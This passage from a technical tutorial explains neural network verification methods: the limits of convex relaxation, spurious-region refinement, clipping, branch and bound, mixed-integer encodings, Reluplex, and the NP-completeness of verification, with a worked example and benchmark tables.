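A convex region that contains the path must also contain (1, 0.5), the midpoint of its two ends. No input produces this pair, but f would be 0 there. A layer-by-layer relaxation passes only a convex region on to the next layer, so it can't exclude the point, and its lower bound on f is at most 0. If we multiply the output weights by T, the true minimum becomes T but the bound is still at most 0, so we can make the error as large as we like by increasing T. Mao and colleagues prove that such networks exist for every convex input region with flat sides that contains more than one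 point.

Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't solve the problem either. For any limit on group size that is a fixed fraction of the network's layers below 1, Mao and colleagues take a network of this kind and insert layers between its two parts that pass their values on unchanged. With enough of these layers, no group includes layers from both parts, so the relaxation still allows the same impossible point. Only a joint relaxation of the entire network is always exact, and computing that is no easier than solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues conclude that the "single-neuron" barrier is a universal barrier for convex relaxations. They checked their proofs by computer. The result also covers smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

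By the theorem, each such relaxation fails on some network. The theorem doesn't establish how large the error is on the networks people actually train or rule out a proof for any particular network, as the running example shows.

Mao and colleagues describe two ways to get exact bounds back. One is to rewrite the network without changing what it computes, by clipping the output as we did for interval bounds. If lo and hi are the true minimum and maximum of f, we can replace the output by

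lo + max(0, f − lo) − max(0, f − hi).

For any value of f, even one it can't actually take, the first ReLU exceeds the second by at least 0 and at most hi − lo. These inequalities are linear, so they still hold after we relax the two ReLUs together, and the new bounds are exactly lo and hi. As before, we have to know these bounds in advance. The construction does show that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network for which multi-neuron bounds are exact, which isn't true of triangle bounds.

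Sometimes the natural network is good enough. The maximum of two numbers in [0, 1] is x2 + max(0, x1 − x2), and the triangle relaxation gives it an upper bound of 1.5. Relaxing the ReLU together with the values of the whole layer gives max(0, x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which lowers the bound to exactly 1. The same kind of inequality proves the property in the running example.

The other way is to divide the inputs into convex pieces that stay convex as they pass through the layers. In the network above, cutting the interval at x = 0 is enough. On each half, the pair (u1, u2) moves along a single straight line, so the joint relaxation excludes the impossible point (1, 0.5) and gives the exact minimum of 1.

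Tighter relaxations can need far fewer pieces. For a network that computes the maximum of d numbers by comparing them one after another, Mao and colleagues show that joint relaxation needs no splitting, while a method based on single neurons needs 2^(d−1) pieces. However, they count the pieces needed for exact bounds and assume that the single-neuron method keeps splitting until every ReLU is stable. A verifier that only has to prove m > 0 can stop splitting a piece as soon as its lower bound is positive.

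## How can assuming the property false help to prove it true?

In the running example, back-substitution reduces the linear bound m ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5 to its minimum over the box, −0.5. This loses the information that the bound is positive on 23/24 of the box, which already proves the property there. A counterexample could only lie in the remaining region near the corner (−1, −1). We can therefore restrict the search to that region and compute new bounds, which are tighter because they have to hold on a much smaller set.

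Yang and colleagues call the part of the relaxation where m ≤ 0 a spurious region if it contains no real counterexample. Their method shrinks this region until it is empty or they give up.

### The second pass on the running example

A counterexample has m ≤ 0. Since m is at least 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5, this expression must also be at most 0. Doubling it gives

x1 + 3·x2 + 3 ≤ 0.

Because x2 ≥ −1, the inequality x1 ≤ −3 − 3·x2 gives x1 ≤ 0. Because x1 ≥ −1, it also gives 3·x2 ≤ −3 − x1 ≤ −2, so x2 ≤ −2/3. The pre-activation z1 = x1 − x2 now ranges only from −1 + 2/3 = −1/3 to 0 + 1 = 1.

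With l = −1/3 and u = 1, the upper line of the triangle has slope 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75, and so

y1 ≤ 0.75·(z1 + 1/3) = 0.75·z1 + 0.25.

Back-substitution with this line gives

m ≥ (x1 + x2 + 2.5) − 0.75·(x1 − x2) − 0.25 = 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 + 2.25.

The minimum is again at (−1, −1), where it equals 0.25. So any counterexample would have a margin that is both at most 0 and at least 0.25. That is impossible, so there are no counterexamples and the property is true.

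| | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0] |
| x2 | [−1, 1] | [−1, −2/3] |
| z1 | [−2, 2] | [−1/3, 1] |
| Upper line for y1 | 0.5·z1 + 1 | 0.75·z1 + 0.25 |
| Lower bound on m | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The first ReLU is still unstable in the second pass, but the proof succeeds because the largest error of that ReLU's upper line has dropped from 1 to 0.25.

### Why the argument is not circular

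The proof assumes that m is not positive and derives a contradiction, so the reasoning is not circular. Each step discards only inputs where a sound bound has already shown the margin to be positive, so no step can discard a real counterexample. If no inputs remain, the box contains no counterexample.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) explains this by minimising m only over inputs where m ≤ 0. If the network has a counterexample, the restriction doesn't change the minimum, because the input in the box where m is lowest is itself a counterexample. If it has none, no inputs satisfy the restriction, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention. The restriction therefore can't lead us to prove a false property.

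The new ranges apply only to counterexamples, not to every input in the box. At the input (1, −1), for example, the network has z1 = 2, which is outside [−1/3, 1]. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) likewise warn that, in their version of the method, although the refined input set contains all the unsafe inputs, the outputs computed from it generally no longer cover everything the network can output.

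When there are several rival classes, a counterexample for one need not be a counterexample for another, so Yang and colleagues go back to the original relaxation for each rival. But once they have ruled out rival 1, they can assume that the right class scores at least as high as rival 1 while they look for a counterexample with rival 2. They start with the rivals that came closest to a proof in the first pass, so that they have these extra constraints when they reach the harder ones.

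We have not proved that m ≥ 0.25 over the whole box, because in the part we discarded we know only that m is positive. To get a bound for the whole box, we can assume m ≤ t for some small positive t instead of m ≤ 0. The constraint becomes x1 + 3·x2 + 3 ≤ 2t, the range of z1 becomes [−(1 + 2t)/3, 1 + 2t], and the upper line becomes 0.75·z1 + 0.25 + 0.5t. The second pass then gives m ≥ 0.25 − 0.5t, which contradicts m ≤ t whenever t is below 1/6. So one round of refinement proves that m ≥ 1/6 everywhere in the box, compared with a true minimum of 0.5.

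### Larger boxes and more rounds

For a box of radius r, the first pass gives m ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 2.5 − r, which proves the property for r below about 0.833. For r from there up to 1.25, we add m ≤ 0 and get

x1 + 3·x2 + 5 − 2r ≤ 0.

With x2 ≥ −r this gives x1 ≤ 5r − 5, and with x1 ≥ −r it gives x2 ≤ r − 5/3. So z1 lies between 5/3 − 2r and 6r − 5. The upper bound is three times as far from zero as the lower one, whatever r is, so the slope of the new line is always 0.75:

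y1 ≤ 0.75·z1 + 1.5r − 1.25.

Back-substitution then gives

m ≥ 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 + 3.75 − 1.5r ≥ 3.75 − 3.5r.

This is positive for r below 3.75/3.5, or about 1.071.

If the bound is still not positive, we can repeat the step. It helps to measure distances from the corner (−r, −r) by writing x1 = −r + a and x2 = −r + b. Let g = 2.5 − 2r be the true minimum margin, and let the current upper line be y1 ≤ s·z1 + k. Then

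m ≥ (1 − s)·a + (1 + s)·b + g − k,

and the lowest value, at the corner, is g − k. If this isn't positive, the assumption m ≤ 0 limits a to (k − g)/(1 − s) and b to (k − g)/(1 + s). Since z1 = a − b, these limits give its new range, and the line over that range has slope (1 + s)/2 and constant (k − g)/2. As long as g is positive, each round more than halves the constant k. Starting from s = 0.5 and k = r, the bound after n rounds is

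5 − 4r − (2.5 − r)/2ⁿ.

| Rounds of refinement | Proves the property for r below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 1.071 |
| 2 | 1.167 |
| 3 | 1.210 |
| 5 | 1.240 |

The property is true for every r below 1.25, and for each such r a finite number of rounds is enough to prove it. At r = 1.25, where the property is false, the bound is −1.25/2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows but never reaches it, as soundness requires.

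Most networks are less obliging. This one has a single unstable ReLU, and its only error comes from that neuron's upper line.

### The algorithm of Yang and colleagues

Their tool, DeepSRGR, works as follows.

1. Run DeepPoly on the whole box. Every rival whose margin has a positive lower bound is finished.
2. For a remaining rival, add m ≤ 0 to the constraints of the relaxation. If a linear program shows that no point satisfies them all, that rival is finished too.
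3. Otherwise, solve two linear programs for every input and every unstable neuron, one for its lowest value and one for its highest. If a neuron's new range no longer includes both signs, treat the neuron as active or inactive from now on.
4. Run DeepPoly again with the new ranges. If the margin's bound is now positive, the rival is finished. If not, go back to step 2.

The tool returns "unknown" if some rival is still left after N rounds. In most of the experiments N is 5.

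One optional change makes the region smaller still. The margin is continuous and is positive at the centre of the box, so if it is negative anywhere, it must be exactly 0 somewhere in between. Yang and colleagues can therefore look for a tie, m = 0, instead of m ≤ 0. (In the running example this changes nothing, because the relaxation allows a tie at every input that the first constraint leaves.)

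Every round starts from smaller ranges, but the resulting relaxation can still include points that the earlier one excluded. Yang and colleagues show this with a single ReLU. On the range [−2, 3], DeepPoly's area rule gives the lower line y ≥ z. On the smaller range [−2, 1], it gives y ≥ 0. The point z = 1, y = 0 satisfies the constraints for the smaller range, whose upper line equals 1 at z = 1, but it violates y ≥ z.

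If neurons keep switching between their two lower lines, the sequence of relaxations may not converge. Yang and colleagues prove the weaker result that some subsequence does. There are only finitely many combinations of lower lines, so at least one recurs infinitely often, and the rounds that use it form a shrinking sequence with a limit. There may be several such limits. The method remains sound even without convergence, since every relaxation contains all the counterexamples. Even a sequence that converges may converge to a nonempty region, in which case the answer stays "unknown" however long the tool runs.

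### What it achieved in 2020

Yang and colleagues tested DeepSRGR on classifiers of handwritten digits, with 50 random images per network and radii that they chose to be hard.

| Network | Radius | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by DeepSRGR | Average seconds | Longest run in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x100 | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 781 | 3,384 |
| 6x100 | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 1,689 | 7,508 |
| 6x200 | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 6,178 | 23,157 |
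| 9x200 | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 8,960 | 61,760 |

The refinement proved 11 to 21 more images robust on each network. In a separate test on three images, it raised the largest provable radius by 29 to 38 percent on the two smallest of seven networks, but by only about 10 to 12 percent on the 9x200 network.

On the 9x200 network, the tool took an average of two and a half hours per image on a server that ran up to 96 processes at once. Most of that time went to solving linear programs. In each round, the tool solves two for each of the image's 784 pixels, or 1,568 in total, plus two for each unstable neuron. It repeats this for every rival label.

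Running DeepSRGR for more rounds hardly helped. Yang and colleagues took the 15 images it had failed to prove on the 3x100 network and raised the limit from 5 rounds to 20, which gave two more proofs. Raising it to 50 gave no more. The regions that the method still could not eliminate after 50 rounds had mostly stopped changing early, and no neuron in them changed its sign or its lower line after the ninth round. On average, the method fixed the sign of only about 9 neurons in each of these regions, compared with about 103 in each region that it newly eliminated.

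An inconclusive run can still be useful, because any counterexample must lie in the box that remains. After the first round in the running example, that box measures 1 by 1/3. Its area is a twelfth of the original box's, so at most a twelfth of the inputs could be misclassified. Yang and colleagues use such volumes to prove that a network is right on at least a given fraction of a box. On three ACAS Xu networks, their upper limit on the misclassified fraction was less than a tenth of DeepPoly's in more than 75 percent of runs.

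### Refinement without linear programs

Kotha and colleagues get rid of the linear programs by attaching a price to the assumption m ≤ 0. Suppose we want an upper bound on x1 at a counterexample. For any price γ ≥ 0, subtracting γ·m from x1 can only raise it, since m is not positive there. So

x1 ≤ x1 − γ·m ≤ x1 − γ·(0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5).

With γ = 2, the x1 terms cancel and the right-hand side becomes −3·x2 − 3, which is at most 0 on the box. This is the same bound as before, x1 ≤ 0. A poor choice of γ gives a weaker bound but never a wrong one, so a verifier can search for good values of γ by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for slopes.

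In ordinary back-substitution, a neuron's range depends only on earlier layers. With the extra term, it also depends on later layers, because m depends on them. Kotha and colleagues therefore go through the layers repeatedly, using the latest ranges each time. On a control problem, this repetition narrowed the ranges in one hidden layer by a factor of about 100. They built the method into α,β-CROWN and proved more robustness properties than the previous best tools on several benchmarks, including one with a network of 167,000 neurons.

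Koller and colleagues reach a similar result with zonotopes. Their relaxation describes inputs and outputs with the same underlying variables, so a constraint on the outputs translates directly into one on the inputs. In the running example it gives the same constraint, x1 + 3·x2 + 3 ≤ 0, because a zonotope has the same upper line as the triangle. The whole calculation consists of matrix operations, which suit graphics processors.

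### Clip-and-Verify

A verifier that splits the input box into pieces may have to bound millions of them, so it can't take minutes to refine each one. Clip-and-Verify, by Zhou and colleagues, refines them using bounds the search already produces. For each piece, the verifier computes a linear lower bound a·x + c on the margin. Most tools keep only the minimum of this bound, but Clip-and-Verify keeps the whole expression. If the piece is still unproved, it uses a·x + c ≤ 0 to narrow down the inputs that could still be counterexamples.

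The less compute-intensive of its two procedures, relaxed clipping, uses a formula to shrink the piece to the smallest box that contains every point satisfying the constraint. Let −δ be the minimum of the bound a·x + c on the piece. If we move input x_i a distance t from the end of its interval that minimizes the bound, and leave the other inputs at their minimizing ends, the bound rises to −δ + |a_i|·t. This stays at or below 0 only while t is at most δ/|a_i|, so x_i keeps at most that length of its interval. In the running example δ = 0.5, and the two lengths are 0.5/0.5 = 1 and 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, which are the sides of the box we found earlier.

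The verifier then evaluates the hidden neurons' saved linear bounds on the smaller box instead of computing new ones. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that this takes 0.3 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation. The margin still needs a new linear bound, because the clipped box always includes the corner where the old bound equals −δ. In the running example, the old bound would still give −0.5 on the smaller box, so the improvement to 0.25 comes entirely from the new upper line.

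Cutting a piece in two before clipping it also helps. The half without the worst corner has a smaller δ, so the same constraint removes more of it.

The second procedure, complete clipping, bounds selected hidden neurons directly under the constraint. For example, z2 = x1 + x2 + 2.5 is at most 0 − 2/3 + 2.5, or about 1.83, on the clipped box. But the constraint leaves only a triangle of that box, and on the triangle we can do better by subtracting x1 + 3·x2 + 3, which is never positive there:

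z2 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2.5) − (x1 + 3·x2 + 3) = −2·x2 − 0.5 ≤ 1.5.

This again uses a Lagrange multiplier, here set to 1. For a single constraint, the best multiplier is either 0 or a value at which some input's coefficient becomes zero, so the procedure only has to sort these candidates and find the right one. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. On one ACAS Xu problem, the procedure averaged 0.0028 seconds per call over 30 million calls. A commercial linear-programming solver that stopped after ten steps took 2.47 seconds and was only slightly more accurate.

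Zhou and colleagues added both procedures to α,β-CROWN. The table shows three sets of problems on which the verifier splits the input box. The first concerns the stability of neural controllers, and the third, networks used in computer systems. The middle column of each group is for runs with relaxed clipping after each split.

| Benchmark | Pieces: no clipping | Pieces: relaxed | Pieces: complete | Seconds: no clipping | Seconds: relaxed | Seconds: complete |
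|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 115 | 98 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 281 | 150 | 169 |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 | 1,166 | 2,846 |

Complete clipping removes up to 96 percent of the pieces but reduces the running time by much less, because each piece takes longer. On nn4sys it nearly doubles the total time. It lets the verifier prove one more property on ACAS Xu and no more on the other two benchmarks.

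The gain is clearer on previously unsolved problems. On a stability property of a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish within the three-day limit. Relaxed clipping finished in about 58 hours and complete clipping in about 22. On a larger version of the same task, only complete clipping finished, in about 29 hours.

Clipping the box works best when there are few inputs, as in these problems. With 784 pixels of equal weight, the formula δ/|a_i| trims a pixel's interval only if δ is less than 1/784 of the gap between the linear bound's lowest and highest values, so the first bound must already be very close to proving the property. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that relaxed clipping can become loose when there are many inputs. For image classifiers, they rely on complete clipping of hidden neurons, using constraints from ReLU splits instead of the negated property.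 On a CIFAR-100 benchmark, where at most 168 properties could be true, this raised the number proved from 119 to 126, or from 121 to 131 when combined with cutting planes.

Competition tools now use both kinds of refinement. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN, which came first, added Clip-and-Verify that year. CORA, which came fourth, used the zonotope method of Koller and colleagues.

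## How does splitting into cases complete the proof, and what does it cost?

In the running example, all the error in the linear bound comes from the first ReLU, whose pre-activation z1 can have either sign. If we treat the two signs as separate cases, as we did to find the true minimum by hand, we don't need to approximate anything. The margin is 2·x2 + 2.5 where z1 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 + 2.5 where z1 ≤ 0. Both expressions are at least 0.5 on the box, so one split proves the property and gives the exact minimum.

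With more unstable neurons, one split is rarely enough, and each unstable neuron can double the number of cases. Complete verifiers differ mainly in how they limit that number.

### Splitting the box

A verifier can also cut the input box into smaller boxes. Each neuron then has a narrower range, so its triangle is smaller. If we cut the running example at x1 = 0, the left half has z1 in [−2, 1], and the upper line is y1 ≤ (z1 + 2)/3. Back-substitution gives

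m ≥ (x1 + x2 + 2.5) − (x1 − x2 + 2)/3 = (2/3)·x1 + (4/3)·x2 + 11/6,

which is lowest at (−1, −1), where it equals −1/6. The right half gives 1/6, so only the left half needs another cut.

| Range of x1 | Range of z1 | Upper line for y1 | Lower bound on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | 0.5·z1 + 1 | −0.5 |
| [−1, 0] | [−2, 1] | (z1 + 2)/3 | −1/6 |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | 2·(z1 + 1)/3 | 1/6 |
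| [−1, −0.5] | [−2, 0.5] | 0.2·z1 + 0.4 | 0.1 |
| [−0.5, 0] | [−1.5, 1] | 0.4·z1 + 0.6 | 0.2 |

Together, the last three boxes cover the original box, and each has a positive bound, which completes the proof. The first ReLU is still unstable in each of them, so the bounds stay below 0.5.

A single cut at x2 = −0.5 is enough to complete the proof, with bounds of 0.1 below the cut and about 0.36 above it. No single cut in x1 is enough, because the left part has a positive bound only if the cut is below −1/3, and the right part only if it is above about −0.28.

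With interval bounds, it is better to cut x1 instead. On a slab where x1 ranges over [a, a + w], y2 is at least a + 1.5 and y1 is at most a + w + 1, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − w. Five equal slabs have width 0.4 and give a bound of 0.1, which proves the property. Four have width 0.5 and give 0, which isn't enough for a strict inequality. Cutting x2 doesn't help, because x1 still ranges over [−1, 1] in each slab, and the bound on the slab along x2 = −1 stays at −1.5 however thin that slab is.

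Input splitting works well when there are few inputs. Halving each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network once gives 32 boxes, but halving each pixel of a 784-pixel image gives 2⁷⁸⁴. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) therefore splits ReLUs when verifying image classifiers.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound can use both kinds of splitting. The algorithm keeps a list of unproved pieces, which at first contains only the whole problem.

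1. Take a piece off the list and compute a lower bound on its margin. If the bound is positive, the piece is finished.
2. Otherwise, find the point where the linear bound is lowest and run the real network on it. If the margin there is zero or less, the point is a counterexample and the property is false.
3. Otherwise, split the piece in two, put both parts on the list and go back to step 1.

If the list becomes empty, the property is true.

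In the running example, the first linear bound is lowest at (−1, −1), where it equals −0.5. The network's real margin there is 0.5, so the point is not a counterexample, and the algorithm splits. Li and colleagues note that finding this point takes almost no extra work, because back-substitution already minimises the linear bound over the box. After a ReLU split, the point may lie outside the current piece, but it is still in the original box, so it is a valid counterexample if the network fails there.

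With ReLU splits, the algorithm always terminates, because each split fixes the sign of one neuron and there are finitely many neurons. Once all the signs are fixed, the network is linear on the piece, and linear inequalities describe the piece. A linear program then finds the exact minimum of the output difference, which either proves robustness on that piece or gives a counterexample.

Input splitting alone doesn't have this guarantee when the margin's minimum is exactly zero. Take a network with one input in [0, 1] and the margin |x − 1/3|, which is zero at x = 1/3. Repeated halving produces endpoints such as 1/4 and 3/8, but never 1/3. The piece containing 1/3 can't have a positive lower bound, and the margin at its endpoints is always positive, so a verifier that tests only endpoints never finishes. Splitting the two ReLUs that compute the absolute value finds the tie immediately.

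### Keeping the split in the bound

Once a verifier has split on a ReLU, it knows the sign of that neuron's pre-activation. In the running example we didn't need this information, because each case had a positive minimum even over the whole box. That was lucky. Consider again the one-input network

f(x) = max(0, x) − 0.5·x + 0.25, with x in [−1, 1].

If the ReLU is active, f = 0.5·x + 0.25, whose minimum over the whole box is −0.25, at x = −1. If it is inactive, f = −0.5·x + 0.25, whose minimum is also −0.25, at x = 1. Both bounds are negative, although f is never below 0.25, because each minimum lies at a point outside its case. There is no neuron left to split.

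α,β-CROWN avoids this error with a method called β-CROWN, which, as Kaulen and colleagues describe in their report on the 2025 competition, builds the split constraints into bound propagation. It uses a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. In the active case x is not negative, so subtracting β·x can only lower the expression:

f ≥ 0.5·x + 0.25 − β·x = (0.5 − β)·x + 0.25.

With β = 0.5 the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.25, the exact minimum. In the inactive case we add β·x instead, and β = 0.5 again gives 0.25. Kotha and colleagues use a multiplier in the same way for the assumption m ≤ 0.

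Here we could have cut the box at x = 0, because the pre-activation is the input itself. For a neuron deeper in the network, the condition z ≥ 0 generally doesn't describe a box in the inputs. Back-substitution therefore adds the term −β·z when it reaches that neuron's layer and carries it back to the inputs with the other terms. Any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can adjust all the multipliers β by gradient steps, together with the slopes of the lower lines. If a combination of splits is impossible, suitable multipliers can raise the bound as high as we like, and the verifier discards the piece.

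### One binary variable per unstable neuron

A general-purpose optimiser can do the splitting if we describe the network as a mixed-integer program, as Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier does. For the first ReLU of the running example, let a be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, and require

y1 ≥ 0

y1 ≥ z1

y1 ≤ 2·a

y1 ≤ z1 + 2·(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y1 ≤ z1, and combining it with the second gives y1 = z1. If a = 0, the third inequality forces y1 to be 0. The two 2s come from the range [−2, 2] of z1. For a general range [l, u], the last two inequalities are y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

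The optimiser starts by letting a be any number from 0 to 1. Adding the last two inequalities then gives 2·y1 ≤ z1 + 2, or

y1 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1,

which is the upper line of the triangle. The relaxed program therefore returns −0.5, at x1 = x2 = −1 with y1 = 1 and a = 0.5. Since a isn't a whole number there, the optimiser branches on a = 0 and a = 1. These are the two cases we started with, and each gives 0.5.

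The encoding remains exact if we use a wider range than necessary, but the relaxation gets worse. With [−10, 10] instead of [−2, 2], the upper line becomes 0.5·z1 + 5, and the first bound drops from −0.5 to −4.5. Tighter ranges for the hidden neurons therefore reduce later branching. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes these ranges with α-CROWN and passes them to a mixed-integer solver.

### Splitting only when repairs fail

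Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built for the ACAS Xu networks, delays splitting as long as possible. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear programs that keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs values that violate their bounds, one at a time. Reluplex also treats each ReLU's pre-activation z and output y as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate y = max(0, z).

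Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x in [0, 1]. They ask whether its output can lie between 0.5 and 1. All the variables start at 0.

1. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5. This makes the first ReLU's output 0.5 too.
2. The first ReLU now has z = 0 and y = 0.5, which is inconsistent. The solver repairs it by raising z to 0.5.
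3. Since z equals the input, x becomes 0.5. The second ReLU's pre-activation becomes −0.5, and its output is already 0, as it should be.

Every constraint now holds, so x = 0.5 is a solution and no split is needed. Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after trying to repair it five times, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. The method is still complete because it eventually splits on any ReLU that keeps needing repair.

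Splits also tighten the bounds on other neurons. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs determined the signs of all the others. When a contradiction appears, the solver identifies which splits caused it. For example, if it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction depends only on the first five, it can undo the last three at once without trying their other cases.

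In an early comparison, Katz and colleagues gave several solvers eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit per question. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three within a second each and ran out of time on the other five. It was fast when it didn't have to split and timed out when it did, according to its logs. Of four general solvers for logical formulas with arithmetic, two answered two questions each and two answered none. In all eight questions, the input being sought exists, so this comparison doesn't test how well the solvers prove that there is none.

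### How many cases?

With k unstable neurons there are 2^k combinations of signs. If all 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there would be about 2·10⁹⁰ combinations, but many may be impossible. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches along a straight line, and k lines cut the plane into at most 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 regions. With 128 ReLUs there are at most 8,257 regions, compared with 2¹²⁸ combinations. The limit grows quickly with the number of inputs.

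A verifier also stops splitting a piece as soon as the piece's bound is positive, usually long before it has fixed every neuron. For the property about a slow, distant aircraft, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits over the 41 networks on which it finished. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, out of a possible 300.

The size of the box has a large effect on proof time, because enlarging a box can make stable neurons unstable but never the reverse. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness around five inputs of one ACAS Xu network. The network was robust around three of them at every radius they tried. The table gives the time Reluplex took for each proof, in seconds.

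| Input | Radius 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 2 | 5 | 57 | 285 | 1,167 | 5,880 |
| Point 3 | 1 | 53 | 99 | 436 | 863 |
| Point 5 | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

At a radius ten times as large, the proof took between about 860 and 2,400 times as long.

The number of cases also depends on how the network is written. In the running example, we can replace the second score by an equal expression with two ReLUs:

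y2 = 2.5 + max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, −x1 − x2).

The network computes the same scores on the box, but all three of its ReLUs are now unstable. Splitting on z1 proves the case z1 ≤ 0 as before, but in the case z1 ≥ 0 the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of only −0.5. That case needs another split, on the sign of x1 + x2, so the proof has three cases instead of two. The competition includes a set of problems made with Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same.

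### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which we can quickly check a proposed solution to a "yes" case. A problem in NP is NP-complete if it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. For verification, the question is whether a counterexample exists, and we can check a proposed one by running the network.

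To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each with three terms, and the question is whether some choice of true and false values makes all the clauses true. The translation has one input x per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and uses 1 − x for "not". For a clause whose terms have the values q1, q2 and q3, the network computes

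1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if all three are false. The ReLU keeps the value at 1 even when several terms are true. All n clauses are true exactly when these values add up to n.

The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, however. If every input is 0.5, each clause has q1 + q2 + q3 = 1.5, so every clause counts as true, even in a formula that has no solution. The construction has to rule out such inputs. Katz and colleagues use a small number ε for this and require that

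max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

lies between 0 and ε. As printed, this step doesn't work, because the expression is 0 at x = 0.5, which the condition allows. But the proof is easy to repair. The expression

x − max(0, 2x − 1)

equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x from there on, so within [0, 1] it is zero only at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

We can then put everything into one margin:

m = (sum of max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3) over all clauses) + (sum of x − max(0, 2x − 1) over all variables).

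No term is negative, so m is zero exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property m > 0 therefore holds on the box if and only if the formula has no solution. A fast method for proving such properties would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The network needs only one hidden layer, as in the running example.

Whether NP-complete problems have a fast algorithm is the P versus NP question, which was still open in late November 2026. On 24 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. An Oxford researcher said that the original question still needs new mathematical methods, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

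The theorem concerns the worst case, and particular problems can be much easier. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark translates 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks with one hidden layer. In 2025, three tools solved all 100 within the time limit. Kaulen and colleagues note that the right answers are known in advance, which makes the benchmark a good test of soundness. SobolBox, a tool that searches by sampling and optimisation, solved 10 and received 33 penalties.

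### Choosing what to split

A verifier with thousands of unstable neurons has to decide which to split first. Li and colleagues compare three rules inside α,β-CROWN. BaBSR uses bounds the verifier has already computed to estimate how much each split would improve the result. FSB tries out promising splits and computes the new bounds, which takes more time and memory per decision. Their own rule, DRG, looks for the neuron that causes the largest error at the point where the linear bound is lowest.

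Suppose two neurons have equal weight and pre-activation ranges [−2, 18] and [−4, 4], and the linear bound is lowest at a point where their pre-activations are 8 and 0. A rule based on width would split the first neuron. At that point, the first neuron's upper line gives 9 instead of 8, an error of 1, and the second's gives 2 instead of 0, an error of 2, so splitting the second neuron removes the larger error.

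DRG multiplies this error by the size of the neuron's coefficient in back-substitution. In the running example, at (−1, −1), the first ReLU has coefficient −1 and error 1, so its score is 1. Neurons with positive coefficients score zero because back-substitution uses their lower line, whose slope the verifier can already optimise. The upper line is fixed by the range, so only a narrower range or a split can improve it.

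The table shows the averages for three CIFAR-10 classifiers and one classifier of handwritten digits.

| Network | Branches: BaBSR | Branches: DRG | Branches: FSB | Seconds: BaBSR | Seconds: DRG | Seconds: FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 25.2 | 30.9 | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 40.7 | 29.4 | 26.1 |
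| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

A few hard problems account for most of the drop from 1,699 branches to 8. The median on that network was one branch with BaBSR and none with DRG, so at least half of the problems needed hardly any splitting under either rule. On the Wide network, a few problems with very large searches made DRG worse than BaBSR on average. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and had the lowest average time on three. DRG had a lower median time than FSB on all four, so it is faster on a typical problem, but trying out splits, as FSB does, saves time on the hard ones.

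The experiments on DRG's design are more informative. When Li and colleagues calculated a neuron's importance from the real network's gradient instead of the coefficients in the linear bound, the average on the Deep network rose from 8 branches to more than 300,000. One likely reason is that a ReLU that is inactive at the chosen point has a gradient of zero, so the rule gives it no importance even if its upper line causes a large error. Counting the errors of lower lines as well as upper lines also raised the average, from 578 branches to 43,855 on the Base network problems that both versions solved.

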